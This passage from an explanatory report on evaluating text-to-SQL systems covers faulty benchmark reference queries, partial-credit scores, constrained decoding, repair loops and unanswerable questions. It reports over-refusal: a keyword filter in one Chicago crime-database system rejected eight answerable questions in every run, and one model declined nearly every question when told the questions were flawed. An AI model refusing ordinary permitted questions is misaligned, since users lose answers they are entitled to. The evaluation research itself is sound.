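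Not all of the loss is undeserved credit. One BIRD question asks for the birth date of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query's condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, and its author evidently meant to exclude both values. The database evaluates the stray `'+-'` as false, so the query excludes only `'-'`. All ten systems lost the point because their queries differed from this reference.

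Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the differences for the system that had ranked first. The system was at fault in 26 percent, the question was ambiguous in 10 percent, and a faulty reference query caused most of the rest. At that rate, the system's own mistakes account for only about 3 of the 12.5 points it lost, though a sample of 50 gives a rough figure. On 36 questions, all ten systems had passed the original test but then differed from the reference in the search. The reference query was at fault in 31 of these, and the systems in two.

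### When the reference query is wrong

When the reference query is faulty, a stricter comparison penalizes systems that answered the question correctly. Faulty references are common enough for this to matter. In Spider, Zhong and colleagues found a reference query for cities with a population `BETWEEN 160000 AND 90000`. SQL expects the smaller number first, so the query can never return a city.

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report the most thorough audit so far. An AI agent flagged suspicious questions, and human SQL experts made the final decisions and looked for similar errors elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8 percent) in a subset of BIRD, and in 76 of 121 (62.8 percent) in Spider 2.0-Snow, a harder successor to Spider. In one BIRD question about pupils in grades 1 to 12, the reference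 query uses a column that also counts kindergarten pupils.

These percentages also count ambiguous questions and errors in the hints that come with a question, so they do not show that more than half of the reference queries are wrong. For a closer figure, Jin and colleagues corrected errors in 100 randomly chosen BIRD questions. They changed 48 of them, and in 41 they had to change the reference query.

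They then rescored 16 systems on the 100 questions. One system, CHESS, rose from 62 to 81 percent and from seventh place to a tie for first, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. For 12 of the questions that CHESS gained, only the reference query had changed, and in 11 of those CHESS's original query matched the corrected reference. With so few questions, some of the movement in the rankings could be chance. However, the ranking on the uncorrected sample was close to the ranking on BIRD's full development set (rank correlation 0.85) and much further from the ranking after correction (0.32). Some results on the BIRD leaderboard therefore probably reflect which systems share the benchmark makers' mistakes. These mistakes also weaken statistical guarantees about a system's error rate, which a later section covers.

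For six of the 100 questions, Jin and colleagues also had to add rows to the database, because a wrong query still returned the right result. One question asked for the slowest lap in a race, and the database stored lap times as text. Sorting them alphabetically gave the right answer only because every lap in the data took less than ten minutes, so they added an eleven-minute lap.

### Similar text and no right answers

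Some evaluators give partial credit for a query that resembles the reference, for example by computing F1, the measure from the previous section, over the words of the two queries. Singh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show how little this can reveal in *Enabling Knowledge Graph Understanding at Scale with the EXplore Your Graphs Engine*. Their system, EXYGEN, gives a language model information about a knowledge graph and asks it for a SPARQL query. They tested it with three open models on the 513 test questions of SciQA, a benchmark about scientific publications, and varied the prompt's contents.

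| Model and prompt | Queries that ran | F1 of the query text | Results that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, description of the graph's structure | 97.7% | 0.371 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, description of the graph's structure | 99.4% | 0.381 | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, structure and example queries | 0.1% | 0.886 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, structure and example queries | 26.5% | 0.884 | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, everything available | 97.8% | 0.770 | 41.9% |

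When the two larger models were given only a description of the graph's structure, nearly all their queries ran, but none returned the reference result, even though the comparison accepted results whose text was 90 percent similar. Some of these queries may still have been useful to a reader. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the reference query returns the metric and score requested in the question, but also the metric's internal identifier. A model that has seen no example queries is unlikely to include that identifier. Every model scored zero with every prompt that lacked examples, which suggests that models learn such conventions from the examples, as well as the structure of a good query.

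Text F1 did not predict whether a query would run. With one prompt, DeepSeek's queries averaged 0.372 if they ran and 0.369 if they failed. The smallest model reached 0.886, but almost none of its queries ran, because it copied the body of the example queries but defined one set of abbreviations for web addresses in the opening lines and then used another. In a similar case, a query with an F1 of 0.946 failed only because of such a mismatch. Text F1 was still somewhat informative, since every combination of model and prompt that scored below 0.4 also had no matching results. Among the better prompts, though, choosing by text F1 would have meant picking the fourth row of the table over the fifth and losing three quarters of the right answers.

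Rewarding similarity to the reference query did not help in training either. Pfeifer and colleagues trained a small model by rewarding it for queries that returned the right answers. When they also rewarded it for resembling the reference query, the share of exactly right answers fell from 47 to 44 percent, a small difference that could be due to chance.

### Partial credit for partly right answers

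Partial credit can also go to results that overlap with the reference result. This **answer-set F1** is the per-question F1 from the previous section, which *Tracing Recurrent and Emergent Hallucination Patterns in Decomposed Text-to-SQL Generation* (2026) writes in terms of rows as

2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of rows in both results, FP the number only in the system's result, and FN the number only in the reference result. *SQLMorph* (2026) makes the case for such scores: execution accuracy gives the same zero to a query that gets one boundary wrong and to one that returns nothing relevant. It counts individual cells and reports precision and recall separately, so that developers can see whether a system returns too much or too little.

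For the question about people who are 30 or older, a query with `age > 30` misses Noa and gets 4 / (4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. A query with no condition on age returns all five people and gets 6 / (6 + 2 + 0) = 0.75. The first query gets partial credit despite a small mistake, but the second scores almost as high even though it leaves out the age condition the person asked for.

Fitch (2026), in *Natural Language Knowledge Graph Query Execution*, objects to answer-set F1 because it gives partial credit even when the system has not answered the question, and because it deducts points for extra rows that are correct. The evidence comes from DBLP-QuAD 2.0, a benchmark about computer science publications. Of its 1,000 reference queries, 723 limit the number of rows, nearly always to ten, without specifying a sort order, so the database returns an arbitrary selection. If 100 publications fit the question,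 a correct query that returns all of them has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18.

Fitch gave a language model clearer names for the relationships in the graph. The share of questions for which the model's result contained all the reference rows rose from 43.0 to 52.9 percent, while one version of answer-set F1 fell from 23.0 to 17.5. Fitch then replaced the faulty references and rewrote the questions, after which the clearer names raised both scores. The fall in F1 is therefore stronger evidence against the old reference queries than against F1. Fitch prefers the first score, but a query that returned every publication in the database would often pass it. Fitch also reports exact matches between results, which avoids this problem.

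The objection about unanswered questions still holds when the references are sound. An average F1 of 0.75 could mean that a system answered three quarters of the questions perfectly and failed the rest, or that it returned the whole staff list every time. Only the first system is useful to someone who needs a complete and correct list.

### What a pass and a fail can show

These scores measure agreement with the reference query, so its mistakes affect all of them. Even when the reference query is correct, a pass and a fail often differ greatly in how strong they are as evidence.

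| Score | If the query passes | If the query fails |
|---|---|---|
| String match | The two queries agree on every database | They differ in wording and may still be equivalent |
| Clause or tree match | They probably agree, if the program checks every part | They differ in structure and may still be equivalent |
| Execution accuracy | They agree on one database | They differ in meaning or in the form of the result, such as an extra column |
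| Test-suite accuracy | They agree on databases chosen to expose near misses | They differ on at least one database, perhaps an unrealistic one |
| Counterexample search | The search found no difference up to its size limit | They differ, and there is a small database that shows how |

Zhong and colleagues point out that string match, true equivalence, test-suite accuracy and execution accuracy run from strictest to most lenient, so any query that passes one also passes the next. The share of queries that are truly equivalent to the reference therefore lies between the string-match score and the test-suite score. The looser forms of clause match do not fit this order, because they can pass queries that are not equivalent.

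For most purposes, execution accuracy on a well-populated database is the best of the scores that are quick to compute. If only a few points separate the systems, a test suite is worth the extra hour of computing.

### When to compare the queries anyway

Comparing queries is still useful when the evaluator has no data to run them on. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that measuring execution accuracy requires access to the database or a copy of it, which firms that host many customers' data often cannot provide. Comparing queries requires only a reference query, but nobody has written one for the questions live users ask, so the method does not help there.

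If many reference queries return nothing on a database, as on the academic one that Osokin and colleagues examined, it is nearly as bad as having no database. Comparing the queries or generating better data is then more informative than comparing two empty results.

Developers also need to know which part of a query went wrong. In the first section's example, the faulty query for where people named Max live has the right FROM and WHERE clauses but the wrong column after SELECT, and execution accuracy gives it a zero. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Natural Language Access to Industrial Smart Meter Data* (2026) reports a score that compares queries clause by clause, alongside strict and relaxed versions of execution accuracy. The gaps between those versions show how many failures come from column order or harmless extra columns.

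Two queries with the same result can also differ in speed. Zhong and colleagues found that systems often join a table the question doesn't need, which slows the query without changing the answer. Finally, comparing queries can help an evaluator decide what to check by hand. A query that returns the right result but looks nothing like the reference may be a legitimate alternative, or it may be right by coincidence, as with the average bonus before Uma joined.

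## Queries that run and return a wrong answer

A system answering live questions has no reference query to compare with its own. It can check whether its query runs, but several kinds of wrong query pass that check.

### One question and three wrong totals

Suppose a shop keeps this table, called Orders:

| id | customer_city | ship_city | status | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lyon | Lyon | completed | 60 |
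| 2 | Lyon | Graz | completed | 30 |
| 3 | Graz | Lyon | completed | 50 |
| 4 | Lyon | Lyon | pending | 40 |

A second table, Items, has one row for each product in an order. Order 1 contains a lamp and a desk, so it has two rows there. The other orders have one each.

The owner asks, "What is our revenue from customers in Lyon?" and means only completed orders. Of the four queries below, only the first is right.

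| Mistake | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM Orders WHERE customer_city = 'Lyon' AND status = 'completed'` | 90 |
| Wrong filter | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM Orders WHERE ship_city = 'Lyon' AND status = 'completed'` | 110 |
| Wrong join | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM Orders JOIN Items ON Items.order_id = Orders.id WHERE customer_city = 'Lyon' AND status = 'completed'` | 150 |
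| Wrong reading of "revenue" | `SELECT SUM(amount) FROM Orders WHERE customer_city = 'Lyon'` | 130 |

All four are believable totals for a small shop, and the database reports no error for any of them.

The wrong filter uses the city the parcel went to instead of the city the customer lives in. *GRIPS* (Mitra, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. California has both a city and a county called Monterey. For a question about high schools in Monterey, the system searched the city column, but in the benchmark "Monterey" meant the county.

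The wrong join pairs each order with each of its items, so order 1 appears twice and the sum becomes 60 + 60 + 30. This duplication is called fan-out, and it distorts proportions as well as totals. In an example from *Aggregation Consistency Errors in Semantic Layers and How to Avoid Them* (2023), a table of users has one woman and one man, but after a join with two other tables, the woman has six times as many rows as the man. `SUM(DISTINCT amount)` would bring the shop's total back to 90, but only because no two of these orders cost the same.

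If the owner asks for a list of orders instead of a total, fan-out produces repeated rows. Someone who copied the list into a spreadsheet and added up the amounts would still get 150. BIRD's scoring rule ignores repeated rows. *ModularSQL* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) used a rule that counts them to rescore the output of a system running on three language models, and the system's scores fell by 5.8 to 6.8 points.

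The last query counts the pending order as revenue. A wrong reading can return the right number until the data change, as with the second bonus formula in the previous section. In *AskWise*, Liang, Mei and Fan (2026) took 1,206 pairs of queries that gave the same answer on the original data, each pair representing two readings of an ambiguous question. After they swapped two values in one column, the queries in 424 of the pairs gave different answers.

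Ties cause a similar problem. *TAHOE* describes a query that ended in `LIMIT 1`, which returns a single row, when the user wanted everyone who tied. One system that Mitra and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake. Asked for the user who earned the first badge of a certain type, it returned all the users who tied, while the reference query returned only one.

### Which mistakes are common

Mitra and colleagues tested a system that gives a language model fixed instructions and examples and asks it for one query. They used questions about athletes' medals and part of BIRD, and sorted every wrong answer by where the mistake first appeared. In a **grounding error**, the system links the question to the wrong column, value, filter or join. In an **operator error**, it finds the relevant data but computes the wrong thing, such as the wrong time range or ranking. An **execution-interface error**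 leaves no usable query or answer, for example because the SQL is invalid.

| Type of error | Medal questions (484 errors) | BIRD (153 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 53.9% | 64.7% |
| Operator | 43.2% | 32.0% |
| Execution interface | 2.9% | 3.3% |

The last row amounts to about 19 of the 637 errors. A gate that also rejected empty outputs would have caught a few more, because some queries in the other groups ran without producing an answer, but most of the errors would still have reached the user. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The accuracy figures that Mitra and colleagues publish imply more than 600 errors on the same medal questions for each of their two models, so it is unclear which run the 484 came from.

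Liang and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they asked two models for up to four candidate queries per question. Of the candidates that matched no reference, 453 ran and 17 failed. Thirty-two of the 453 were harmless, since they matched once their columns were reordered. Others had real faults, such as a join that added two students with no friendship record to a list of friend counts.

The mix of mistakes depends on the database and on the information given to the model about it. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on a standard business database with only eight tables, and gave the model the relevant column names. Wrong grouping or aggregation accounted for an estimated 60 to 70 percent of the queries that ran but returned a wrong answer, and wrong joins and filters for 15 to 20 percent each. Supplying the names probably removed many of the grounding errors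 that a larger database would have produced.

### When more queries run

Making more queries run can lower the average accuracy of the queries that run, because the additional ones may be wrong more often than those that already ran. Adding a missing pair of quotation marks to a failed query produces a right answer if nothing else was wrong, but if the model had also misunderstood the question, it replaces an error message with a wrong number.

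Most failures in the Chicago crime database were harmless because the query did not run and so returned no wrong answer. Rao, Swarnakar and Syed (2026), in *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL*, asked 96 questions about 8.6 million crime records, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and repeated each test five times. The database has column names in capitals, which PostgreSQL recognizes only inside double quotes. With a one-sentence prompt, the simpler of their two systems often left out the quotes, and only 67.1 percent of its queries ran. With a longer prompt that explained how the tables fit together and gave ten rules, including one about quotes, 99.0 percent ran, and accuracy rose from 62.1 to 93.1 percent. In an average run, queries that failed to run fell from 31.6 to 1.0, while wrong results rose only from 4.8 to 5.6.

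Results on the business database were more mixed. When GPT-4o-mini had no information about the tables, only 12 of its 500 queries ran, and 11 of those were right. With the column names and a program that corrected misnamed columns, 487 ran, of which 313 were right and 174 wrong. The system became far more useful, but the accuracy of the queries that ran fell from 92 to 64 percent. Ranking the two versions by that accuracy alone would favor the first, which answered almost no questions.

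### Forcing a valid format

A developer can also make every output valid through constrained decoding, which blocks text that would break the format, as in the FactNet test. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested it on simple generated problems with three small language models of 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the decoder enforced a JSON format with room only for the answer.

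| Share of outputs | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 61.5% | 100.0% |
| Right answer, whether or not the output is valid | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right answer in a valid output (executable accuracy) | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

A program reading these outputs would have received almost as many right answers as before, 11 per hundred instead of 12. But the roughly 38 outputs it could previously reject had become wrong answers that it would accept. Answer accuracy fell much further than executable accuracy because some of the rejected outputs had contained the right answer in a broken wrapper.

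The averages also hide large differences between the models. Ray's figures imply that executable accuracy fell from about 9 to 3 percent for the smallest model and from 24 to 12 percent for the next smallest, but rose from 3 to 19 percent for the largest, SmolLM2. Enforcing the JSON format helped SmolLM2 because it was so bad at writing JSON without enforcement.

True-or-false logic problems were an exception among the tasks. When the prompt asked for JSON, the models often gave the right value in a malformed object. Enforcing the format raised validity from 33.3 to 100 percent and executable accuracy from 27.2 to 33.3 percent, although answer accuracy fell from 36.8 to 33.3 percent. Valid but wrong outputs still rose from about 6 to 67 percent. Random guessing would average 50 percent on such problems, so they were too hard for these models with or without enforcement.

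In a more practical test, Ray had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn 200 requests into calendar entries. All the outputs were valid with or without the format enforced, but enforcing it cut executable accuracy from 91.5 to 48.0 percent. One request for a 30-minute meeting became a valid entry lasting 180 minutes. Of the 104 faulty entries, 102 had only the duration wrong, which suggests that the model had a specific problem filling in that field rather than a general loss of ability.

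There is good evidence that the constraint itself need not do harm. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that if the right answer fits the format, and the model's reasoning beforehand stays the same, blocking invalid text cannot make that answer less likely. Its probability changes from p to

p / Z,

where Z is at most 1. To get Z, one takes the probability the model gave to permitted text at each step of writing the right answer, and multiplies these together. Suppose, in a single step, a model has a 30 percent chance of a right answer, a 30 percent chance of a valid wrong one and a 40 percent chance of something malformed. Then Z is 0.6, and blocking the malformed outputs leaves a 50 percent chance of a right answer and a 50 percent chance of a wrong one. The system gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and a delivered answer is no more reliable than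 before.

Nguyen and colleagues had six models join the last letters of several names. With the reasoning kept fixed, constrained decoding raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points. *The Format Tax* (2026) likewise attributes most of the loss in accuracy to asking for a format, and only a little to the decoder.

These findings are compatible with Ray's if the small models lost accuracy because the enforced format kept them from working out the answer first. In a smaller test on four models, Ray let them reason freely and then put the answer into JSON. Every output was valid, and executable accuracy was 40.7 percent, compared with 26.8 percent for the answer-only format. The test had only 20 examples per type of task, so the exact gain is uncertain, but the advice to let a model finish reasoning before enforcing a format seems sound.

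### Repairing a query until it runs

A repair loop sends the database's error message back to the model and asks for another attempt. The second Chicago system's loop allowed three attempts per question. Its first attempts failed the check 160 times, and the loop repaired every one, meaning that a later attempt ran. Rao and colleagues do not report how many repaired queries were right, but their other figures set a lower limit. With the one-sentence prompt, the loop repaired 146 queries over five runs, and the system returned 32 wrong results in total. Even if all 32 came from repaired queries, the other 114 repaired queries, or 78 percent, were right.

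The loop was therefore well worth having with that prompt, but about four to six wrong results per run remained with every prompt, because the loop only responds to errors and these queries caused none. One question asked for the number of districts with no homicides. The reference answer was 4, but the system answered 23, the number of districts in the database's own list, so the query seems to have counted them all. Another asked how many districts reported a crime "in each year", and the system gave one overall figure instead of one per year.

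A repair can also create a wrong answer. In the first section's example, a query used a column called city, but the table has only place and birthplace. *SafeQL* repairs such a query by substituting an existing column that is close in meaning to the missing one. If it chooses birthplace rather than the correct column, place, the user gets Ulm and Riga instead of an error message. *Post-SQLFix* (2026) notes that a repaired query can run successfully even if the repair changed parts that were already correct.

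On BIRD, *SafeQL* removed 83.0 percent of one system's execution errors and 87.4 percent of another's, counting empty results as errors. Accuracy rose by 5.8 and 5.2 points, to 63.3 and 69.4 percent, so roughly a third of the answers were still wrong. An older method, which asks the model to look for mistakes without running the query, removed 4.2 and 11.0 percent of the errors but slightly lowered both systems' accuracy.

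Telling the model that its result is wrong may not be enough either. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* compared each result with the reference and, after a mismatch, asked the model to try again with hints such as the expected number of rows. This corrected none of the 174 wrong results. Giving the model better information before it writes the query can help more. Mitra and colleagues gave their models a short list of the columns and values that matched words in the question, along with examples chosen to suit the question, and accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 points.

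Even when a query returns the correct result, the user can receive a wrong answer. In both Chicago systems, the language model wrote the final sentence and sometimes changed the digits. One query correctly returned 2,158,897 arrests, but the model wrote 2,158,806. Of 849 answers that should have repeated a single large number, only 47 percent did so exactly. The problem disappeared partway through the tests, although Rao and colleagues had not changed their code. They suspect a change at the company hosting the model but could not confirm it.

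### Four counts for every system

The second Chicago system also had a filter that used a fixed list of words to reject questions it judged irrelevant. It rejected the same 8 of the 96 questions in every run, although the database could answer all of them. One was "Which year had the highest number of homicide offenses?", rejected because neither "which" nor "highest" was on the list. With the longer prompts, the simpler system had only one or two failed queries per run for a repair loop to fix, so the eight rejections lowered accuracy more than repair could raise it. Across those prompts, the simpler system averaged 92.2 percent accuracy and the more elaborate one 86.8 percent.

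A single accuracy score would show that the elaborate system was worse, but not that its main fault was refusing good questions. An evaluation should therefore report four counts: right, executable but wrong, failed and declined. The table gives them for the systems in this section, as percentages of all questions.

| System | Right | Executable but wrong | Failed | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
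| Small models, JSON requested | 12.0 | 49.5 | 38.5 | 0 |
| Small models, JSON enforced | 11.0 | 88.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Business database, no table information | 2.2 | 0.2 | 97.6 | 0 |
| Business database, column names and corrections | 62.6 | 34.8 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Chicago, simple system, one-sentence prompt | 62.1 | 5.0 | 32.9 | 0 |
| Chicago, simple system, prompt with rules | 93.1 | 5.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chicago, filter and repair, one-sentence prompt | 85.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 8.3 |
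| Chicago, filter and repair, prompt with rules | 86.2 | 5.4 | 0 | 8.3 |

The first two rows are almost identical in the first column, and the second row looks like a large improvement in the third, but the second column shows the harm. Rows from different studies are not comparable because the questions and scoring rules differ. The Chicago figures, for instance, rely on a language model to judge results that did not match the reference exactly, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

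When a system repairs its outputs, the evaluator should also record how many of the repaired outputs are correct. This takes one more comparison with the reference and shows whether the repair loop produces correct answers or only removes error messages.

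## Kinds of non-answer

The Chicago filter wrongly rejected eight questions. If they had asked about hospital bills, which a crime database doesn't record, rejecting them would have been right, but the table of four counts would look the same. An evaluator therefore needs to know why a system gave no answer, as well as how often.

Evaluations often merge the seven outcomes below. The examples come from an imaginary hospital database.

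| Outcome | Example | When it is right | How a scorer can recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | The query begins with SELCT | Never | The parser or format check rejects it |
| Timeout | The query pairs every patient with every other patient | Never | The database cancels the query at the time limit |
| Empty result | A search for patients who died of measles finds no rows | The true answer is "none" | The query runs and returns no rows, and so does a sound reference query |
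| "The database does not hold this" | Someone asks for shoe sizes, which nobody recorded | The question is unanswerable | The question has a label saying so, and the reply names what is missing |
| "I am not sure" | Two attempts at the query give different totals | The withheld answer would probably have been wrong | The system declines an answerable question and gives doubt as its reason; judging the choice also takes the withheld answer |
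| Refusal on policy grounds | A visitor asks for a named patient's diagnosis | A rule forbids the answer | The test includes the rules, or the access software logs a block |
| Request for clarification | "Recent" could mean this week or this year | The readings give different answers and the user can choose | The question has a label for ambiguity, and a judge checks that the request addresses it |

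Malformed outputs and timeouts are failures of the system, so neither shows whether the question has an answer. A query that times out might succeed on a faster machine.

Policy refusals can come from the software around the model. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for querying a large database of hospital records. The tool accepts only queries that read data, so if someone asks it to delete a patient's record, it should block the query even if the model wrote it correctly. A scorer that counts the block as a failed query would penalize the system for a safeguard that worked.

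### Questions that no query can answer

An **unanswerable question** is one that no system can answer from the given database, text or other knowledge source. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) classifies a question by the set of queries that correctly answer it, counting equivalent queries once. The question is unanswerable if the set is empty and ambiguous if it contains two or more queries.

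The examples use a university database. It has no table of staff, so nobody can use it to list the administrative staff of the engineering department. It has tables of teachers and courses but nothing connecting them, so nobody can list the professors who teach a given course. A request for letter grades fails for another reason, since the database stores grades as numbers and has no rule for converting them. A one-line note with the rule would make that question answerable, so answerability depends on the documentation as well as the data.

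A system can also fail to find an answer that exists. One question in the M3 tests concerned patients with a body mass index between 35.0 and 35.9. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B wrote that the database had no direct data on body mass index and used a general code for obesity instead, although the database had a code for exactly that range. If the model had declined to answer and given the same explanation, its reply would have looked just like a correct statement that the database does not hold the data.

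The scorer therefore needs a label for each question. Unanswerable questions are harder to label correctly, because one working query proves that a question is answerable, whereas someone has to search the whole database and its documentation to show that no such query exists.

Lee, Chay and colleagues (2024) built *TrustSQL*, a benchmark in which half of the test questions are infeasible, their term for unanswerable. They wrote many of these by inventing a column and asking about it as if it existed. The examples here are for an orchestra database with four tables and 23 columns.

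| Type | Question | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Missing column that resembles a real one | What is the average attendance capacity for all the shows? | The database records attendance but not capacity |
| Missing column that would suit the database | Which orchestra has the most members? | A column for the number of members |
| Missing column on an unrelated subject | What aircraft does Charles Dutoit own? | A column for conductors' aircraft |
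| Task beyond SQL | Identify the top three significant features that influence attendance. | A statistical analysis |
| Outside knowledge | What advantages does diversity bring to an orchestra? | Knowledge that no table contains |

One of the more careful systems tested failed to catch the problem with the question about capacity. GPT-3.5 wrote the query, and the stronger GPT-4o checked the question beforehand and the query afterward. The system still averaged the attendance column and returned 1326.4, which a reader would take for a typical hall's capacity.

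The task beyond SQL is less clearly unanswerable. The orchestra database may well contain the data for an analysis of attendance, which a system that can also run statistical software could attempt. Such a question is unanswerable only for a system limited to SQL, so a benchmark's labels can go out of date as systems gain tools.

### From SQuAD 2.0 to databases

Tests with unanswerable questions became well known through reading comprehension, in which a system answers questions about a passage of text. Every answer in the original SQuAD benchmark of 2016 was a phrase from the passage, so a system could always pick the most likely phrase without checking whether the passage contained an answer. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang released SQuAD 2.0, which added questions that the passage does not answer. A system should decline to answer these, even if the answer is common knowledge.

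Other benchmarks soon included such questions. QuAC, released the same year, contains conversations about Wikipedia passages, and 17.3 percent of its training questions are marked as having no answer in the text, according to *PassiveQA* (Baidya, 2026). TriageSQL brought the idea to databases in 2020 by asking systems to classify questions by type. In *Do I have the Knowledge to Answer?*, Patidar, Faldu and colleagues (2022) built what they describe as the first such benchmark for knowledge graphs. AbstentionBench (2025), discussed in a later section, covers 20 datasets.

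*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on SQuAD 2.0 and three newer sets, each with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. A model scored a point for answering an answerable question correctly or for declining an unanswerable one. Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.6 percent on SQuAD 2.0 and 50.8 percent on the hardest of the newer sets, where a program that declined every question would have scored 50 percent. It correctly answered only 7.2 percent of the answerable questions in that set, so nearly all its points came from declining. Papers that report a combined score like this should also report separate scores for the two kinds of question.

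### When the right answer is "none"

If someone asks the hospital database which patients died of measles and none did, the correct query returns no rows, and "none" is a complete answer. The question is answerable under Sullutrone and colleagues' definition because a correct query exists.

Patidar and colleagues would call a question with an empty answer unanswerable, because they require the answer to be non-empty. They label a question NK ("no knowledge") if no valid query exists for it, and NA ("no answer") if a valid query exists but returns nothing. *Iterative Repair with Weak Verifiers for Few-shot Transfer in KBQA with Unanswerability* (2024) further divides NA questions by whether the graph lacks a single fact or a whole entity on the path to the answer.

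Their definition makes sense for their data. They made questions unanswerable by deleting parts of a knowledge graph. In one example, they delete the fact that the researcher C. Manning works at Stanford. A query for Manning's employer then returns nothing, but it would be wrong to tell the user that Manning has no employer. Reading an empty result as "none" assumes that the data are complete, which database researchers call the closed-world assumption. A hospital's record of deaths on its wards may be complete enough for this, but a public knowledge graph usually isn't, so the better reply is that the graph has no record of an employer.

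Even with complete data, a faulty query can produce the answer "none". One M3 question was about patients who received a nutritional substance after a collapsed lung caused by a procedure. The right answer was 1, but the model reported 0, probably because its query looked for fixed diagnosis codes when it should have matched the descriptions.

Many benchmarks treat empty results as errors because of that kind of mistake. *SafeQL* does the same, but notes that an empty result is not always wrong. Its example of a mistaken one comes from a query that searches for "leo" when the database has "Leo". The repair replaces the value with a similar one from the database, and repairs of this kind removed 71 percent of one system's empty results and 84 percent of another's. The same method could replace measles in the measles question with a similar disease and return the patients who died of that.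 Users of *SafeQL* can turn off repair for each type of error, and a hospital would be wise to turn it off for empty results.

A system can also get credit for an empty result by accident. Patidar and colleagues tested RnG-KBQA, which was trained only on answerable questions, on questions for which an entire category of entity had been removed. It returned nothing for about 40 percent of them, which counted as the right answer. But it never indicated that no query was possible, which was the right judgment in every case. For another system, ReTraCk, they counted a query that failed to run as a judgment that no query was possible. ReTraCk was also trained only on answerable questions, but it got credit for that judgment on 34.8 percent of the same questions, presumably because its queries had failed.

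Training on unanswerable questions helped RnG-KBQA. It then correctly returned no answer for 86.4 percent of all the unanswerable questions, and produced the right query or NK label for 59.4 percent. Its score on answerable questions fell slightly, from 78.1 to 75.9.

### Questions with a false premise

A question may contain a false assumption. "Which of the patients who died of measles had a vaccination record?" assumes that some patients died of measles. If none did, a correct query returns no rows, and a reader could easily conclude that the measles victims were unvaccinated. A helpful system would report that no patient died of measles. The misleading empty list gets full marks for execution accuracy, so a scorer also has to read any explanation the system gives.

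In *PremiseSQL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on flawed questions. They took 1,800 ordinary questions from Spider and BIRD and made a flawed version of each, for example by adding a contradiction or removing a column that the question needs. They gave each model both versions under three prompts.

| Prompt | Flaws noticed | Original questions for which the model wrote a query |
|---|---|---|
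| No warning | 31.9% | 98.8% |
| "The question may contain errors" | 67.2% | 90.3% |
| The question is flawed | 93.1% | 52.3% |

The third prompt is false for the original questions, so it tests whether a model will contradict its instructions. Qwen3.5-397B hardly ever did, writing a query for only 0.4 percent of the originals. Because it also declined almost every flawed question, a benchmark made up only of flawed questions would have ranked it at the top.

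With the milder warning, the models detected 97 percent of the questions with contradictory conditions but only 24 percent of the ambiguous ones. Language models helped create and screen the flawed questions, so real users' mistakes may be harder or easier to detect.

### When to ask the user

Sullutrone and colleagues want the system to ask what the user means when a question is ambiguous and to explain what is missing when it is unanswerable. For "List recent courses", the system would ask about the time frame, and for "List the students in my department", it would say that it needs the name of the department.

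Baidya distinguishes kinds of non-answer by whether the user could supply the missing information. Someone who asks "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" can say how long they have worked for their employer, and the answer may depend on it. But if the university's database has no table of staff, the user can't supply one, so asking for more details would only waste their time.

Benchmarks differ in how they treat ambiguous questions. In an example from Lin and colleagues, a model is asked about the "person with id 5" and silently assumes that this means an actor. Lin and colleagues want the system to withhold the query instead. Lee and colleagues leave ambiguous questions out of their benchmark. *ARCS* (2026) points out that Spider and BIRD assume each question has one meaning and one reference query, so a system that asks for clarification gets no credit.

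To score a request for clarification properly, an evaluation has to answer the request and check the system's next output. Sullutrone and colleagues use language models to simulate a user who answers the system's questions. The eight open models they tested often wrote a wrong query even after a useful reply. Giving credit for a good question alone would therefore overstate how many users got what they wanted.

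### One hundred questions about hospital records

Al Attrach and colleagues also tested how M3 handles unanswerable questions. They drew 100 at random from the 233 in EHRSQL 2024, a benchmark of questions about hospital records, and used gpt-oss-20B as the model. At least two people read each response, one with technical and one with clinical expertise.

| Response | Questions |
|---|---|
| Declined | 69 |
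| Answered from a column that did not match the question | 12 |
| Answered from general knowledge | 15 |
| Other, including requests for clarification | 4 |

With a sample of 100, the true rate of declining could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 77 percent. The same model got 93 of 100 answerable questions right, so it was much better at writing queries than at declining unanswerable questions.

The 12 answers from mismatched columns are the most worrying. When asked for the invoice numbers of living female patients, the model returned event identifiers and labeled them as invoice numbers. Its query ran on real records, so the answer would have passed an answer gate.

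The 15 answers from general knowledge included a summary of the side effects of propofol, an anesthetic. The benchmark counts any such answer as an error, even if it is accurate. That rule is fair for a tool whose users expect its answers to come from the records, but a correct summary of side effects does less harm than a made-up invoice number. Some of the four remaining responses may also have been reasonable. If the scorer accepted all four, the 69 would become 73.

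### How scorers detect a refusal

The M3 count relied on people, which is practical for 100 responses but not for 100,000. Larger evaluations need an automatic rule, and the choice of rule can change the score.

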